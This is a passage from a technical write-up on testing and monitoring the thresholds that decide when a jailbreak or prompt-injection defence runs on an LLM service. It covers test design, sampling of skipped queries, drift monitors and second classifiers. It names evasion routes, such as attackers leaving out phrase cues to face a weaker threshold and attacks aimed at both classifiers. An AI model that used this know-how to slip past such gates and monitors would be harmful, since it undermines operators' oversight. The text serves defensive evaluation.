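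*Reflex-Guard* proposes a threshold of 0.03 only for prompts that contain signs of DrAttack, such as "As a researcher" or "For educational purposes", and 0.25 otherwise. An attacker who knew the rule could leave out those phrases and face the 0.25 threshold, which is easier to evade. In a gate, using 0.03 for all prompts makes more sense, provided that the extra computation from running the defence more often is acceptable.

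### What a fair test needs

A threshold can look good because the operator tested it on the same inputs used to choose it. Separating the tuning and test data prevents this only if no near-duplicates appear in both. Near-duplicates within the test data also make a small test look large. *Reflex-Guard*'s 2,568 harmful test prompts include 800 made from 100 instructions by translating them back and forth and swapping synonyms, and another 800 made from 315 Bengali questions, so at most 1,383 of the prompts are independent. Tehabsim and colleagues found that all 500 SAA prompts in MTK's published test data made the same request. They built a new set with 850 different requests, and MTK's detection rate on Llama 2 hardly changed (11.2%, compared with 11.4%), so the repeated request doesn't explain the low rate.

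A fair test also holds out whole attack families, as Kisielewicz and colleagues did, because a random split leaves examples of every family in the tuning data. The harmless prompts should come from real traffic and include some that look suspicious. *Confidently Wrong* found that the detector ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46% of one set of harmless prompts containing words typical of injection attacks, while two versions of Prompt Guard flagged 19% and 13%. The test set can contain a higher share of attacks than normal traffic does, as long as the tester recalculates the trigger rate for a realistic base rate.

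To measure how many attacks are missed because of the gate, the tester has to run the same defence without it, once on every test input. Recording the defence's verdict and the gate's score for each input lets the tester calculate gate recall, trigger rate and end-to-end recall for any threshold without running the defence again. The most useful number is the share of attacks that the defence stops but the gate would have skipped. If a test of 1,000 independent attacks finds no such cases, the true share is probably below 0.4%.

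Results from a single reference set aren't enough to evaluate a gate that uses stored examples. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 random seeds, each drawing a different reference set. On Mistral, MTK's detection rate for SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, even when only the reference set changed. The published seeds gave the best average AUROC of all the runs on three of the four models and the second best on the other.

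Adding examples of a missed attack can reduce detection of other attacks, and sometimes of the missed attack itself. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 stored malicious prompts with ones resembling SAA and recalculated the threshold, detection of SAA on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. MTK measures departures from a normal pattern, so a nearest-example gate may react differently. Even so, the operator should retest every attack family after each change to the reference set.

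Testers who count successful attacks also need to check the judge. Tehabsim and colleagues manually audited 40 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and only 3 met a stricter standard of practical harm. Testers also need to include attackers who can adapt to the gate, and to state how many attempts these attackers get and how much they know about it. Tehabsim and colleagues used only published attack prompts, so an attacker who targeted these detectors would probably do better.

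### Noticing when a threshold has gone out of date

A threshold can stop working if users change their habits, if the provider replaces the embedding model or if a new attack appears. Changes in harmless traffic are the easiest to notice. If the example service normally triggers the defence on about 8% of a million daily queries, chance moves that figure by only a few hundredths of a percentage point from day to day, so a jump to 8.5% means something has changed.

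A new attack that doesn't cross the threshold won't trigger the defence, so it may not change the trigger rate. The most direct way to find such attacks is to run the defence on a random sample of skipped inputs. Running it after the answer has been sent avoids making users wait, but is too late to stop the attack.

The sample has to be large. At a threshold of 0.70, the example service skips 919,160 queries, of which 80 are attacks, and the defence would detect about 76 of those. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the operator has to run the defence on about 36,000 skipped queries, almost half as many as the gate normally sends to it. If the defence also flags 1% of harmless queries, someone has to pick out an average of three real attacks from about 360 false alarms.

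Detecting an increase in missed attacks requires a larger sample. The operator needs about 120,000 queries to have a good chance of noticing that the number of missed attacks has doubled, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. That is more than the 80,840 queries on which the defence already runs. The operator can spread the sample over several days, but an attack may then go unnoticed for that long.

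Sampling more heavily just below the threshold helps find some attacks. Between 0.60 and 0.70, the example service skips 65 attacks among about 220,000 queries, and a sample of about 10,700 from that range has a 95% chance of including at least one. Below 0.60, there are only 15 attacks among about 700,000 queries, and the same chance requires a sample of about 147,000. A new attack that looks completely ordinary will fall into this lower range, so the operator has to sample both ranges and should weight each attack found by the inverse of the sampling rate in its range.

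Automatic drift monitors use fewer runs of the defence, but they may react too late. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), one monitor typically raised its first alarm when attacks from a new family had reached 11.5% of traffic, and another at 13.4%. On the example service, that would be more than 100 times the normal base rate. The more sensitive monitor also raised an alarm on 14 of 90 streams in which nothing had changed. Adapting to a new family usually took 600 or 900 labelled examples.

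A more targeted monitor looks for runs of unfamiliar attacks. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare each prompt's internal representation with calibration prompts from every known attack method. For one method with n calibration prompts, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as unusual as the new one) / (n + 1)

If only 4 of 99 calibration prompts are at least as unusual as the new prompt, p is 0.05. The monitor averages −log p over the last ten prompts for each known method and keeps the lowest average, which belongs to the method that fits best. If this lowest average stays high for three prompts in a row, the monitor raises an alarm, and every later prompt goes to a stricter check.

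This version detected 45.8% of unseen attack methods, and one that uses the entire history detected 64.8%. Adding either monitor to MTK or Prompt Guard 2 raised the share of originally successful jailbreaks that were escalated by 7 to 10 percentage points. But Qian and colleagues assume a stream made up of attacks, so their monitor would suit an account the defence has already flagged better than a service's whole traffic, where a few attacks would be lost among harmless prompts.

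A second classifier can check inputs that the first one does not flag. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) recommends escalating an input if the main classifier gives it a low score and a second classifier scores it at 0.99 or above, even when overall traffic looks normal. This could catch an attack aimed at one classifier without running the defence on thousands of random inputs. It offers less protection against attacks aimed at both, which still worked in the paper's tests.
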